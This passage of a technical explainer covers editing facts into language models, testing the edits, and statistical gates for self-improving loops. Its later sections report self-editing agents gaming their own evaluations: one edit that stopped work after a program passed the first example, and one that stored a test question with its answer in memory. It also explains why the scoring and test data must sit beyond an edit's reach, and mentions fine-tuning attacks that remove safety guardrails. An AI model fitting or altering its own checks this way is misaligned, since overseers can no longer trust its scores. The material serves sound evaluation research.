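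In this example, the output for the edited key is always λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂). The last column of the table shows the output for an unedited key, (0.6, 0.8), which partly overlaps with the edited key and gave 0 before the edit.

| λ₁ | λ₂ | New weights | Output for the edited key (target 1) | Output for the bystander (was 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 9 | 1 | (0.9, 0) | 0.9 | 0.54 |
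| 1 | 9 | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Towards infinity | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | Towards infinity | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

ROME corresponds to an infinite λ₁. It writes one fact exactly, using the change that least affects the outputs for the preserved keys. MEMIT minimises the objective with finite weights, so it balances writing new facts accurately against preserving old ones, and it can write thousands of facts together. AlphaEdit, from 2025, corresponds to an infinite λ₂, so the outputs for the preserved keys must not change at all. It cannot make any edit in the example, because the identity matrix protects every direction. But if only (0, 1) needed protecting, AlphaEdit could set the weights to (1, 0), which writes the new fact exactly and leaves the old one unchanged. In a real model, it restricts Δ to directions that the preserved keys barely use.

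A real value is a vector with thousands of entries, and moving it halfway to the target may not be enough to change the model's answer from "Whitlock" to "Ferrer". A small L therefore doesn't guarantee the new answer.

Even when an edit works, it can be shallow. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) tested realistic updates, such as new chief executives, using fictional people. When Qwen3-32B answered immediately, it got 90% of the new facts right in their original wording after editing with ROME, 91% with MEMIT and 97% with AlphaEdit. When it reasoned step by step first, those figures fell to 5%, 10% and 18%. On standard questions that needed the new fact as a step towards another answer, it scored below 5% with all three methods, with or without reasoning. One plausible reason is that the editor tunes the value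 on short prompts that lead straight to the answer, while a reasoning model approaches the fact through many other sentences.

### Training on text about the new fact

The alternative is to train the model, usually through a LoRA module, on text about Ferrer's appointment. The choice of text matters a great deal. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) wrote twenty invented facts into Qwen3-4B one at a time. They repeated each fact in two fixed formats in one condition, and in another used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

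After the twentieth fact, the model answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen correctly in the repeated condition, against 46% in the varied one. Most of this difference came from how the researchers wrote the later facts, which suggests that repetitive training damages what the model has already learned. Repetition also taught the model to recite facts it couldn't use. Right after a single edit, the share of answers that at least stated the fact was 26 to 28 points higher than the share that answered the question, compared with 3 or 4 points higher after training on varied examples. When the fact was in the prompt, the unedited model's answers stated it 91% of the time.

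Recitation is also a problem when the training text is a whole passage. In *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a LoRA module on a short biography of a songwriter. When asked which artists he had written for, the model recited the biography, because it had learned the new facts only as parts of that passage.

Self-distillation is meant to fix this by training the model on answers it writes itself. The teacher is the original model with the passage in its prompt, and the student is the copy being edited, which doesn't see the passage. The student writes an answer, and at each token, training moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher doesn't need to be a stronger model, because it can get the fact from the passage.

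The student starts with no information about Ferrer, so its answers wander off the subject and the teacher can't usefully correct them. In HPSE, a method from Liu, Dong and colleagues, the teacher supplies the next token whenever it assigns a high probability to one that the student rates as much less likely. The teacher supplied 26.8% of tokens in the first round of training and 1.7% by the third. HPSE also keeps some ordinary training on the passage.

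With Qwen2.5-7B, HPSE raised a LoRA editor's accuracy from 73.3% to 83.2% on single new facts and from 32.0% to 54.7% on questions that combined several new facts. General knowledge did not decline. The teacher's interventions account for only a small part of the gain. Averaged over the two kinds of question, ordinary LoRA training scored 52.6% and self-distillation alone scored 49.4%. Combining them gave 66.5%, and adding the teacher's interventions raised that to 68.9%.

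When Gao and colleagues gave the teacher only a bare statement of the new fact, its reasoning often included a remark that the user wanted it to accept something contrary to real-world knowledge, and the student learned to treat the fact as a temporary premise. Gao and colleagues therefore present the fact within a background story that explains how the change came about. The model then recalls older facts about the same subject and writes questions that require both the old and new facts, such as which city the company led by Luis Ferrer is based in. The student learns to answer these questions without seeing the story.

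On the realistic updates, with step-by-step reasoning, this method correctly answered 94.4% of the standard multi-step questions and 99.0% of those that combined two or three new facts. Ordinary training on direct questions scored 83.5% and 37.5%. Distillation on direct questions scored 92.0% and 84.4%, so the multi-step training questions helped mainly when the model had to combine several new facts.

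Implausible facts were harder to teach. When Gao and colleagues trained on final answers alone, accuracy on a set of counterfactual edits fell from 89.0% to 43.6% once the model reasoned before answering, because it recalled the new fact, called it fictional and went back to the old one. Training on the teacher's reasoning as well brought accuracy to 83.0%. A loop that writes true corrections should get results closer to those on the realistic set, but a method that stops the model from rejecting the claim about Ferrer would probably also stop it from rejecting a hoax. Gao and colleagues had Gemini 3 write their stories, and any detail a generator invents goes into the training along with the fact, so using the real announcement seems safer where one exists.

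O'Neill and colleagues' results look less favourable to distillation, which preserved only 13% to 31% accuracy on earlier facts, compared with 46% for direct training on the varied examples. But their teacher model was given only a bare statement of each fact, the set-up in which Gao and colleagues' teacher responded sceptically. The direct training also used examples written by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5. There is good evidence that varied text works better than repeated text, but it is still unclear whether distillation adds much when a strong model can write the examples.

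### Keeping edits in separate modules

Some editing methods leave the original weights unchanged and store each edit separately. GRACE keeps a list of keys with replacement values for one layer. When a question produces an internal state close enough to a stored key, GRACE replaces the layer's output with the matching value. Otherwise the model behaves exactly as before.

The hard part is deciding when a stored edit applies. *MEMOIR* (2025) reports scores for several such systems after 15,000 edits to a Llama 3 model. GRACE got 99% of the edited questions right but only 28% of their rewordings, since a reworded question often falls outside the stored key's range. WISE got 43% of the edited questions and 41% of the rewordings right. MEMOIR, which also writes to a separate memory, got 87% and 78%. All three left at least 98% of unrelated answers unchanged.

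(Another small family, which includes MEND, trains a second network to produce the weight change. According to *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026), these editors tend to generalise poorly and need retraining for each new fact.)

### Consequences for testing and undoing

A closed-form edit is most likely to damage other facts about the same subject. A language model reads from left to right, so at the last token of "Orrin Marine" it hasn't yet seen whether the sentence is about the chief executive or the headquarters. If both sentences begin with the company's name, they produce the same key, and the edit changes the value for both. Tests of locality should therefore check Orrin's other facts first, then other companies. They should also let the model reason before it answers, because these edits did badly when Gao and colleagues tested them that way.

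The formula makes an edit unusually easy to undo. RKᵀ and KKᵀ are both sums with one term per edit, so if the ledger stores each edit's key and gap, an operator can remove the bad edit's terms and recalculate Δ as though the edit had never happened. This works for a single layer if every key and gap comes from the original weights, as in Liu, Liu and colleagues' method, but not if the editor measured them on a model that earlier edits had already changed.

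Training doesn't protect old knowledge unless someone adds a term for it, so side effects can appear anywhere and the tests have to be broad. After O'Neill and colleagues trained in twenty facts using varied examples, average accuracy on 100 unrelated benchmark questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. Gao and colleagues saw no such loss on a general knowledge test, so the damage is avoidable. However, their model occasionally applied new knowledge where it didn't belong. For Orrin, such a model might name Ferrer when asked who was chief executive two years ago. A LoRA module is no longer easy to remove once the loop merges it and trains the next module on the result, because the later module may depend on the earlier one.

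When edits are stored in separate modules, the tests should focus on whether each edit is triggered by rewordings that should trigger it and not by similar questions that shouldn't. Deleting an entry from a list like GRACE's restores the old behaviour, but *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) points out that a memory which compresses many facts into trained parameters needs retraining or rebuilding to revise one of them. Old entries also pile up, so the loop should retire an edit when a newer one replaces it.

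With retrieval, a test has to cover the search as well as the model, because a correct entry doesn't help if the search misses it when the user words the question differently. Undoing an edit means deleting or restoring an entry, and the answer can link to the announcement it came from. According to *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, the main trade-off is that knowledge inside the model saves retrieval work but is harder to trace to a source or delete precisely. After a weight edit, only the ledger connects Ferrer's name to the announcement.

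## Testing a single edit

Once the loop has a candidate containing the Ferrer edit, it must test what the edit changed. The sheet below shows this test for Orrin Marine. The company and the details in the sheet are fictional.

| Check | Question or task | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Who is the chief executive of Orrin Marine? | Luis Ferrer |
| Generality | Who runs the pump maker Orrin? | Luis Ferrer |
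| Generality | Name the head of Orrin Marine. Reply with the name only. | Luis Ferrer |
| Generality | Which company does Luis Ferrer lead? | Orrin Marine |
| Ripple effects | Is Dana Whitlock still Orrin's chief executive? | No |
| Ripple effects | Where did Orrin's chief executive study? | Ferrer's university |
| Locality, same subject | Who ran Orrin Marine two years ago? | Dana Whitlock |
| Locality, same subject | Where is Orrin Marine's headquarters? | Aberdeen, as before |
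| Locality, similar name | Who is the chief executive of Orrin Foods? | Same answer as before |
| Locality, unrelated | Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | Same answer as before |
| General ability | Fixed sets of reading, mathematics and coding problems | Score close to the incumbent's |
| Refusal and safety | What is Luis Ferrer's home address? | The model declines |
| Refusal and safety | Fixed sets of harmful requests, and of harmless ones that look risky | Refuses the first set, answers the second |

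The tester puts every question to both the edited model and the unedited one, to see which answers the edit changed. A full test would have about twenty wordings of the main question and several hundred unrelated questions. The models would answer each question with and without step-by-step reasoning.

### Efficacy and teacher forcing

An efficacy test detects an edit that didn't take effect, but shows little about whether the model can use the fact beyond the edit's wording. Researchers have also often measured efficacy in a way that overstates success.

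In teacher forcing, the tester gives the model the earlier tokens of the correct answer before it predicts each next one. Suppose the model splits "Luis Ferrer" into three tokens, "Luis", "Fer" and "rer". The tester supplies the question and records the model's top choice for the first token. The tester then adds "Luis", regardless of what the model chose, and records the second choice, then adds "Fer" and records the third. The score is the share of tokens that match. A model that would still answer "Dana Whitlock" gets the first token wrong, but "rer" is easy to guess after "Luis Fer", so the model can score a third or more without being able to name Ferrer.

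If a model always writes its most likely token, a perfect score under teacher forcing does mean it would begin its answer with the right name unaided. The inflation comes from partial credit. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, took 2,000 questions from ZsRE, a standard test set, and had a second model judge an unedited Llama 3's answers. Llama 3 got about a third right. Its teacher-forced score was 40.6% on those questions and 37.6% on the rest, so the score barely depended on whether the model knew the answer.

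In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much such shortcuts matter. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering collections, and edited only answers the model had got wrong. They applied each edit to a fresh copy of the model and scored the result with two tests. The usual editing test gives the model only the question, uses teacher forcing, stops at the length of the right answer and counts matching tokens. The realistic test adds a short instruction, lets the model write until it stops on its own, and has a second model mark the answer right or wrong.

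Across six editing methods and three models, average success was 95.6% on the usual test and 38.9% on the realistic one. (The paper's headline figure of 38.5% is for one model, Llama 2.) Scores on two older question sets also fell, to 43.8% and 55.7%, so harder questions explain little of the drop. Yang and colleagues also varied the parts of the test separately, using 3,000 QAEdit questions with Llama 3. Their results are arranged here so that each row adds one change to the row above and shows how that change affected success. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning on the new answer.

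| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| With an instruction before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| And no teacher forcing | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| And a model as judge | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| And the model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

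Removing teacher forcing lowered these methods' scores by 8 to 38 points. Letting the model decide when to stop caused a larger drop for every method except GRACE. Edited models often gave the right answer and kept going. One answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st", then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". Others repeated the right name, which the judge was instructed to mark as wrong, so part of the last drop reflects clumsy answers rather than false ones.

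The tested models date from 2023 and 2024, and better editors have appeared since. Tests still use teacher forcing, which *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) describes as conventional and criticizes for the same reason.

Older test sets also contain many questions that the model could already answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, found that an unedited Llama 2 scored between 37% and 61% on three of these sets. They therefore turned facts from Wikidata into questions, kept only those that a given model got wrong, and sampled about 2,000 for each of three models, so efficacy before editing was zero. FT-M, which had scored almost 100% on the older sets, corrected only about 60% of the errors on two of the models.

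GRACE was one of the two most effective methods in this benchmark but corrected almost nothing in Yang and colleagues' realistic test. The likely reason is that Huang, Chen and colleagues measured efficacy with the same question they used for the edit. GRACE does badly when other text precedes that question. A loop that tests an edit only with its original wording could therefore choose the method least useful to its users.

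### Generality

Generality questions reveal edits that depend on a particular phrasing, and such edits are common. In tests by Gao and colleagues, ROME edits worked for 90% of the facts in their original wording but only 37.7% when reworded.

The rewordings should differ in form as well as vocabulary. Huang, Chen and colleagues used yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed questions (such as "Which company does Ferrer lead?") alongside plain rephrasings. Most methods raised the average score across these forms only slightly, and GRACE lowered it below the unedited model's. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* uses multiple-choice questions that offer the old answer, the new answer, an unrelated answer and "uncertain". For Orrin, this would distinguish a model that still answers "Whitlock" from one that the edit has shifted to the unrelated answer or "uncertain".

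When a loop corrects several facts about one subject together, such as Orrin's chief executive and headquarters, the edit needs extra care. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, tested MEMIT-Merge, an editor designed for this case, on Qwen2.5-7B. The edited model gave 99.2% of the new facts when completing a statement like the one used for editing, but only 75.5% when responding to a user's instruction.

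They explain the gap by measuring the vectors involved. The editor has to find a single value vector that produces all the new facts about the subject. The researchers added random noise to that vector until the model no longer reliably gave the right answer. An edit of one isolated fact tolerated noise of size 92.9 on average, but a joint edit tolerated only 23.3. Rephrasing a statement as a question or instruction shifted the layer's output by about 26.1, which is harmless for an isolated edit but too much for a joint one. An editor they designed to tolerate such shifts raised the 75.5% to 86.7%. For a loop, the simplest precaution is to include instructions in the form that users send.

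No list of rewordings is complete, and single questions don't test what happens later in a conversation. Huang, Chen and colleagues told edited models up to ten times that their answer was wrong. Of the three models tested, Llama 2 quickly abandoned the edited answers whichever editing method was used, while the other two kept those made with ROME and MEMIT. The sheet could include a few such challenges, provided that they offer no evidence, because a model should give up Ferrer's name if a user produces a later announcement.

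### Ripple effects

The ripple question about where Orrin's chief executive studied is fair only if the incumbent model can already answer correctly when asked directly where Ferrer studied. The tester should ask it that first and drop the ripple question if it can't.

The unedited model's answers to multi-step questions matter too. In Huang, Chen and colleagues' benchmark, unedited models got some of these questions right even though they had the underlying fact wrong, perhaps because they had memorised the final answers. Most editing methods lowered the models' scores on these questions. A tester who looked only at the edited model would credit the edit with some answers the model already had right.

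It is often hard to decide which facts belong on the list. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that philosophers have struggled with this problem, known as belief revision, for decades. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country, and the new fact doesn't settle which. Ordinary corrections can be incomplete in the same way. If a correction says that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, it doesn't include the new address.

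Other consequences are only more or less likely. If biologists reclassify a species as a vertebrate, the chance that it is venomous changes, but experts may reasonably disagree about how much. Averaging their estimates doesn't help much if they are split evenly between two answers.

To get an exact standard for judging edits, Hase and colleagues generated sentences in which some facts made others more likely, as with a person's place of education and occupation. They trained a language model on these sentences from scratch. A Bayesian model fitted to the same data supplied the correct probability of each related fact after an edit. This standard is exact only because the researchers wrote the rules that generated the sentences. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from the correct ones.

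A change of chief executive is easier to test than most edits because several consequences follow from the meaning of the office. Whitlock can't still hold it, and "the head of Orrin" now refers to Ferrer. Whether Whitlock keeps a board seat or Orrin still builds its planned factory depends on facts outside the edit. The sheet should score only the settled consequences and any others the announcement covers. If the loop can't settle any of a correction's consequences, a perfect ripple score means very little.

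### Locality

A locality score depends heavily on which questions the tester picks. Yang and colleagues used randomly chosen questions about other subjects. After a single ROME edit to fix a QAEdit error, locality on their realistic test was 92% to 96%, depending on the model. Huang, Chen and colleagues asked about the edited subject itself. For example, after editing the stored fact about who OpenAI's chief scientist is, they asked who its chief executive is. On two of their three models, five of the seven editing methods, including ROME, left fewer than 40% of such answers unchanged.

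The two studies differ in other ways, but the mechanism should cause damage close to the edit. Liu, Si and colleagues suggest that an isolated edit overfits, so the model tends to produce the new content whenever the subject comes up. In their tests, damage also reached subjects with similar names. After an edit stating that Elon Musk released the iPhone 16, the model also credited him or his company with the iPhone 11. This is why the sheet includes Orrin Foods.

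Scoring needs care too. Many tests compare the edited model's answers with an answer key, but the model in Liu, Xu and colleagues' study knew only a third of the ZsRE answers. It can't lose knowledge that it never had, so the other questions can't reveal that kind of damage. Liu, Xu and colleagues instead compare the model with itself before and after the edit. One of their measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities at the end of the question:

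D = Σ p(x) · ln( p(x) / q(x) )

Here p(x) is the probability of token x before the edit, q(x) is its probability afterwards, and the sum runs over all tokens. D is zero if the probabilities are unchanged. Suppose the incumbent gives "Aberdeen" a probability of 0.9 and the candidate gives it 0.6. If we treat all other tokens as one alternative, D = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23. The candidate still answers "Aberdeen", so comparing answers would reveal no change, but a few more edits like this could change the answer.

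Their second measure is the overlap between the model's ten most likely next tokens before and after editing. To compare the measures, they weakened MEMIT's protection of old knowledge (λ₂ in the editing formula) by a factor of 10,000. On one dataset, the strict answer-key score rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%, while the overlap fell from 93.7% to 70.8%. They had written 2,000 facts at once, so a single edit should cause much smaller shifts. Both measures cover only the start of the answer, so they miss later errors. They are also affected by harmless changes, such as opening with "The" instead of "Aberdeen".

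### General ability, refusals and safety

To check general ability, the tester runs the same benchmark problems on the model before and after the edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this with six language tests on two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The average score stayed within 0.5 points of the unedited score for one model and within 1.8 points for the other. These tests can detect broad damage, such as the 19-point fall that O'Neill and colleagues measured after twenty edits. They can easily miss a small loss from one edit, or a loss in a skill that the benchmark doesn't cover.

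An edit might also change what the model refuses to do. Hase and colleagues mention attacks that use fine-tuning to remove a model's safety guardrails. An edit made by training changes the weights in a similar way, so refusals need checking even after a factual correction. The home-address question is on the sheet because thirty training sentences about Ferrer could make the model more likely to answer any question about him.

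The tester should count both new refusals and new answers, because a model that refuses everything would pass on the harmful requests but fail on the harmless ones. A fixed list still covers only the requests its writers thought of. For example, a model may decline a plainly harmful question but answer it when a user presents it as fiction.

### Grading the answers

Researchers can sometimes use a package registry to grade an edit. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, studied coding models that recommend software packages that don't exist, which is dangerous because an attacker can register malicious code under the invented name. They looked up each name in PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and counted it as real only if it had a release before the model's knowledge cutoff. Without the date requirement,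 a name that the model invented and somebody later registered would pass.

Small LoRA modules, trained on 50 prompts at a time and tested on three models, reduced the share of recommended packages that didn't exist from 44.2% to 15.3% on prompts outside the training set. In the same study, Llama 3.1 almost stopped naming packages after it was edited with ROME. On the edited prompts, the share of its answers that contained an invented package fell from 83.2% to 15.9%, but the share containing at least one real package fell from 81.5% to 1.1%. A check for wrong answers therefore needs a matching check that right answers still appear.

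Even an exact check covers only part of the question. A PyPI lookup can confirm that a package exists, but not that it suits the task. For Orrin, an official company register could confirm Ferrer's name and appointment date, but software would still have to find the name in the model's answer and interpret the claims about him.

Strict text matching is a poor way to judge a model's answers. On the ZsRE questions that Llama 3 could answer, it accepted only 0.5% of the answers, because the model's wording differed from the answer key. Many researchers therefore use a second model as a judge. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the question, the right answer and the edited model's answer, and report that its verdicts agreed with human judgments better than exact matching did.

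Judges still make mistakes, and even a low error rate can make a strict gate reject a good edit. The invented gate for Orrin requires at least 18 correct answers out of 20 rewordings and allows at most 2 changes among 400 unrelated answers. If an edit is perfect and the judge errs on 1% of answers, the edit will almost certainly pass the first test. In the second, the judge will wrongly mark about four answers as changed, and the gate will reject the edit about 76% of the time. The loop can avoid most of these errors by first comparing the text of each answer before and after the edit, then sending the judge only the answers that differ.

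Published scores for fact-checkers, such as the 86 out of 100 in Seo and colleagues' ranking, are only a rough guide to a judge's error rate. Comparing an answer with a known name should be easier than checking a statement against a document, but the example shows that even a 1% error rate can be too high. The operator should have people grade a few hundred of the loop's own answers and record how often the judge passes wrong answers and how often it fails right ones. The sample should include traps, such as an answer that names Ferrer as Whitlock's successor but says Whitlock is still in charge. The judge should also be a different model from the proposer, because the same model might repeat its own errors.

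### Which checks can block a commit alone

A single clear failure is enough to block an edit if the failure is itself a defect. The gate should reject the candidate if it answers the edit's own wording incorrectly, still calls Whitlock the chief executive, places the headquarters outside Aberdeen, or keeps repeating Ferrer's name. The gate should also reject a candidate that helps with a seriously harmful request the incumbent refused. If answers vary between runs, the tester should repeat the question a few times on both models before the gate decides.

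A wrong answer to a two-step ripple question is a weaker reason to reject an edit, because the model would usually have answered incorrectly before the edit too. These results are more useful when combined into a success rate over many edits, which shows whether the editing method works.

Benchmark scores, refusal rates and unrelated answers also need to be pooled across edits, because the damage from one edit is usually too small to measure. Suppose each edit spoils one unrelated answer in 2,000. A test of 400 unrelated questions would have only an 18% chance of including a spoiled answer, so most edits would look harmless. If the damage adds up, a hundred edits would spoil about 20 of the 400 answers, which is easy to detect. By then the loop has committed all hundred edits, and the pooled score doesn't show which ones caused the damage.

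## Deciding when the evidence is enough to commit

The simplest gate commits a candidate whenever the candidate scores higher than the current version. A loop that tries many candidates will keep finding some that pass this gate by luck.

### Why a higher score isn't enough

Suppose a loop tests eight candidates on the same 500 questions. (Zhang and Li's mathematics loop also builds eight at a time.) All eight are worthless. Each turns some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, on about 4% of the questions in total, and the two kinds of change are equally likely. Score a question +1 if only the candidate gets it right, −1 if only the incumbent does, and 0 otherwise. The true average is zero, and the standard deviation per question is √0.04 = 0.2. The standard error, which is the typical gap between a measured average and the true one, is then

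0.2 / √500 ≈ 0.009, or 0.9 percentage points.

If the candidates' sampling errors are independent, the best of eight averages 1.42 standard errors above zero, an apparent gain of about 1.3 points. At least one of the eight beats the incumbent about 99% of the time, so this gate almost always commits a worthless edit. If each round uses new questions, a model that hasn't improved would appear to gain 13 points over ten rounds.

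Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, report a case from an agent that writes programs and edits its own instructions. One edit told the agent to finish once its program seemed to pass the first example in the problem. On 40 validation problems, four scores rose and two fell, which raised the average from 60.5% to 64.5%, and the gate committed the edit. On 300 test problems, the average fell from 75.1% to 67.0%. In one of those problems, the new program handled the first example but failed the second. The validation result was weak evidence because, if rises and falls are equally likely, at least four of six changed scores will rise 34% of the time.

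### Comparing answers question by question

A gate can remove much of the noise by giving both models the same questions and analysing the differences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the reason. For scores a and b on the same question,

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b)

An edited model is nearly identical to the incumbent, so the two tend to miss the same questions and their scores have a positive covariance. If both get 80% of 500 questions right, treating their scores as unrelated gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for the difference. Pairing their answers question by question reduces it to 0.9 points if 4% of the answers change between right and wrong. An unpaired test would need eight times as many questions to be as precise.

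Asking each question several times also helps, because a model's answers vary from run to run. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them. Without pairing, two models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Setting the model to always give its most likely answer is a poor substitute for averaging because, as Miller points out, it changes the behaviour under test. In one of his examples, it also triples the variance that averaging can't remove.

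Wu and colleagues use a paired test for right-or-wrong answers. Let W be the number of questions that only the candidate gets right and L the number that only the incumbent gets right. If the candidate is no better, each of these W + L questions is at best a fair coin toss, so the p-value is the chance of at least W heads in W + L tosses. With 20 such questions, 14 wins and 6 losses give p = 0.058, and 15 wins and 5 losses give p = 0.021. A gate at the 5% level needs 15 wins, which is a net gain of 10 questions, or an apparent 2 percentage points on a 500-question test. If the gate tests eight candidates and divides the 5% between them, it needs 16 wins. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public comparison of language models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after this kind of correction.

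The test assumes that the questions are independent, but twenty rewordings of one question tend to succeed or fail together. Miller found that the correct standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, was three times the naive one. The usual remedy is to treat each group of related questions as one unit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the standard errors are half their true size, a gate meant to pass 5% of worthless edits passes about 20%. A loop could copy a check from the same paper by comparing two sets of answers from the same model. If the gate reports an improvement between them more often than its stated error rate, its statistics are wrong.

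### Hidden test sets wear out

A proposer that has access to the test questions can fit its edits to them, so a loop should hide some of them. But every decision based on the hidden questions reveals something about them, and the proposer's later edits may depend on those decisions.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how large the resulting bias can be. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss. No classifier can predict such labels with more than 50% accuracy. An imaginary analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets. The analyst had used the hidden examples to decide which attributes to keep, though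 not to train the classifier in the ordinary sense.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, is software that sits between the analyst and the hidden data. It compares the training score with the hidden score. If they roughly agree, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing new. If they disagree, it returns the hidden score with random noise added. With n hidden examples, the number of queries it can answer grows exponentially with n, as long as the number of queries that expose overfitting grows more slowly than n². In the experiment it prevented the false 63%, but its answers could be off by about 4 points, which is too imprecise for a loop whose edits move a score by a point or less.

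Small test sets quickly become unreliable when they are reused. In a stress test, Gao, Qi and Cui let an agent edit its memory and its rules for selecting evidence, using the same 20 questions to write and judge each edit. After ten rounds, the score on those questions had risen by 24.4 points. The score on 100 separate test questions peaked at 5.1 points above its starting level after one round, then finished 2.2 points below that level. One accepted edit stored one of the 20 questions in memory along with its answer.

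The safest policy is to use new questions for every decision. Wu and colleagues show that if the supply is limited, a loop can freeze the candidate and then draw questions at random from a large fixed pool, including ones it has used before. The test is then valid for accuracy on that pool but not on questions outside it, so a proposer that has gradually fitted its edits to the pool will still pass.

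### A budget for false commits

Even with fresh questions and a correct paired test, a 5% risk per edit adds up. A loop that tests 200 worthless edits at that level should expect to commit about ten of them. Statistical Gödel Machines, the framework that Wu and colleagues propose, limits the chance of making even one false commit during the whole run. It works as follows:

1. The proposer writes candidates and may screen them on development questions, which the final test doesn't use.
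2. The loop selects one candidate and freezes it, together with the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test.
3. Before it draws any confirmation questions, it permanently records how much of the error budget this test will spend. Call this amount αₖ for the k-th test.
4. It compares the two models on the confirmation questions and commits the candidate only if the test passes at level αₖ.
5. It records the outcome and the spent amount, even if the test failed or crashed. The next edit starts from whichever model is now the incumbent.

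The amounts must add up to no more than the total budget δ. For a run of unknown length, one choice is αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1)). Since 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), neighbouring terms cancel and the infinite sum is exactly δ. With δ = 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. If the operator knows there will be at most 200 tests, each can have 0.025%.

The proof is short. Let Fₖ be the event that the k-th test produces a false commit. If the k-th candidate is no better than the incumbent, the test passes it with probability at most αₖ. If it is better, no false commit can occur. Therefore

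P(at least one false commit) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + … ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … ≤ δ

The first step uses the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one of several events happening can't exceed the sum of their chances. It doesn't require the events to be independent, so the proposer may learn from every earlier result. But each test must be valid given everything that happened before it, which is why the candidate has to be frozen before the loop draws the questions.

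The proof also fails if an edit can alter the scoring, read the confirmation questions or reset the count of tests. Wu and colleagues therefore put the evaluator, access to confirmation data, the test code and the budget records in the protected layer. Restarting the software must not reset the budget, and a change to the scoring rule needs a new argument that the guarantee still holds. In a fact-editing loop, an easy mistake would be to use the incumbent model to grade the answers, because each commit would then change the grader.

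In a small demonstration, Wu and colleagues applied the procedure to an image classifier, with 25,000 paired draws per test. The first candidate had 3,941 wins and 954 losses, so the loop committed it. The second gained 0.43 points on the development images but had 401 wins and 405 losses in the confirmation test, so the loop kept the incumbent. These two decisions show that the procedure runs, but they are too few to measure its error rate.

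In one of their simulations, the loop chose settings for a program that computes integrals. A gate that relied on eight screening questions harmed the program at least once in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The budgeted gate never did, but it used about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary gate that allowed 5% risk on every test also made no false commits, and it needed fewer evaluations than the budgeted gate. In another set of simulations, the budget cut the share of runs with a false commit from 3.4–4.0% to at most 0.2%. Nearly all the commits it prevented would have had no effect, and the final scores were lower because the gate also rejected more of the useful edits.

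Later tests get a smaller share of the error budget, so they miss more real improvements. With at most 512 observations, an edit with a true gain of 0.10 on the simulation's scale was accepted 29% of the time at the 5% level and under 5% of the time at the tenth test's level. No test could have accepted it more than 15% of the time at the tenth test's level with that many observations.

Even a valid guarantee covers only the average score on the chosen questions. The loop may never find an improvement, and an edit that raises the average may still cause rare but serious errors. The guarantee also stops holding if the questions that matter change, as they do when facts go out of date.

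### How many questions a gain needs

Wu and colleagues give a formula for the number of paired questions that is enough to detect a true gain μ:

n > (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

Here α is the risk of a false commit and β is the chance of missing a real gain. For a 5% risk (α = 0.05) and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain (β = 0.2), the squared bracket is about 9, so n is about 18/μ². Detecting a gain of 5 points (μ = 0.05) takes about 7,200 pairs, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 180,000.

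This formula gives a sufficient number of questions for a Hoeffding test, which assumes only that each difference lies between −1 and 1. A better test may need far fewer. The table compares the formula with a rough estimate for the win-and-loss test when 4% of answers change between right and wrong. The columns for 200 tests divide a 5% error budget equally among the tests.

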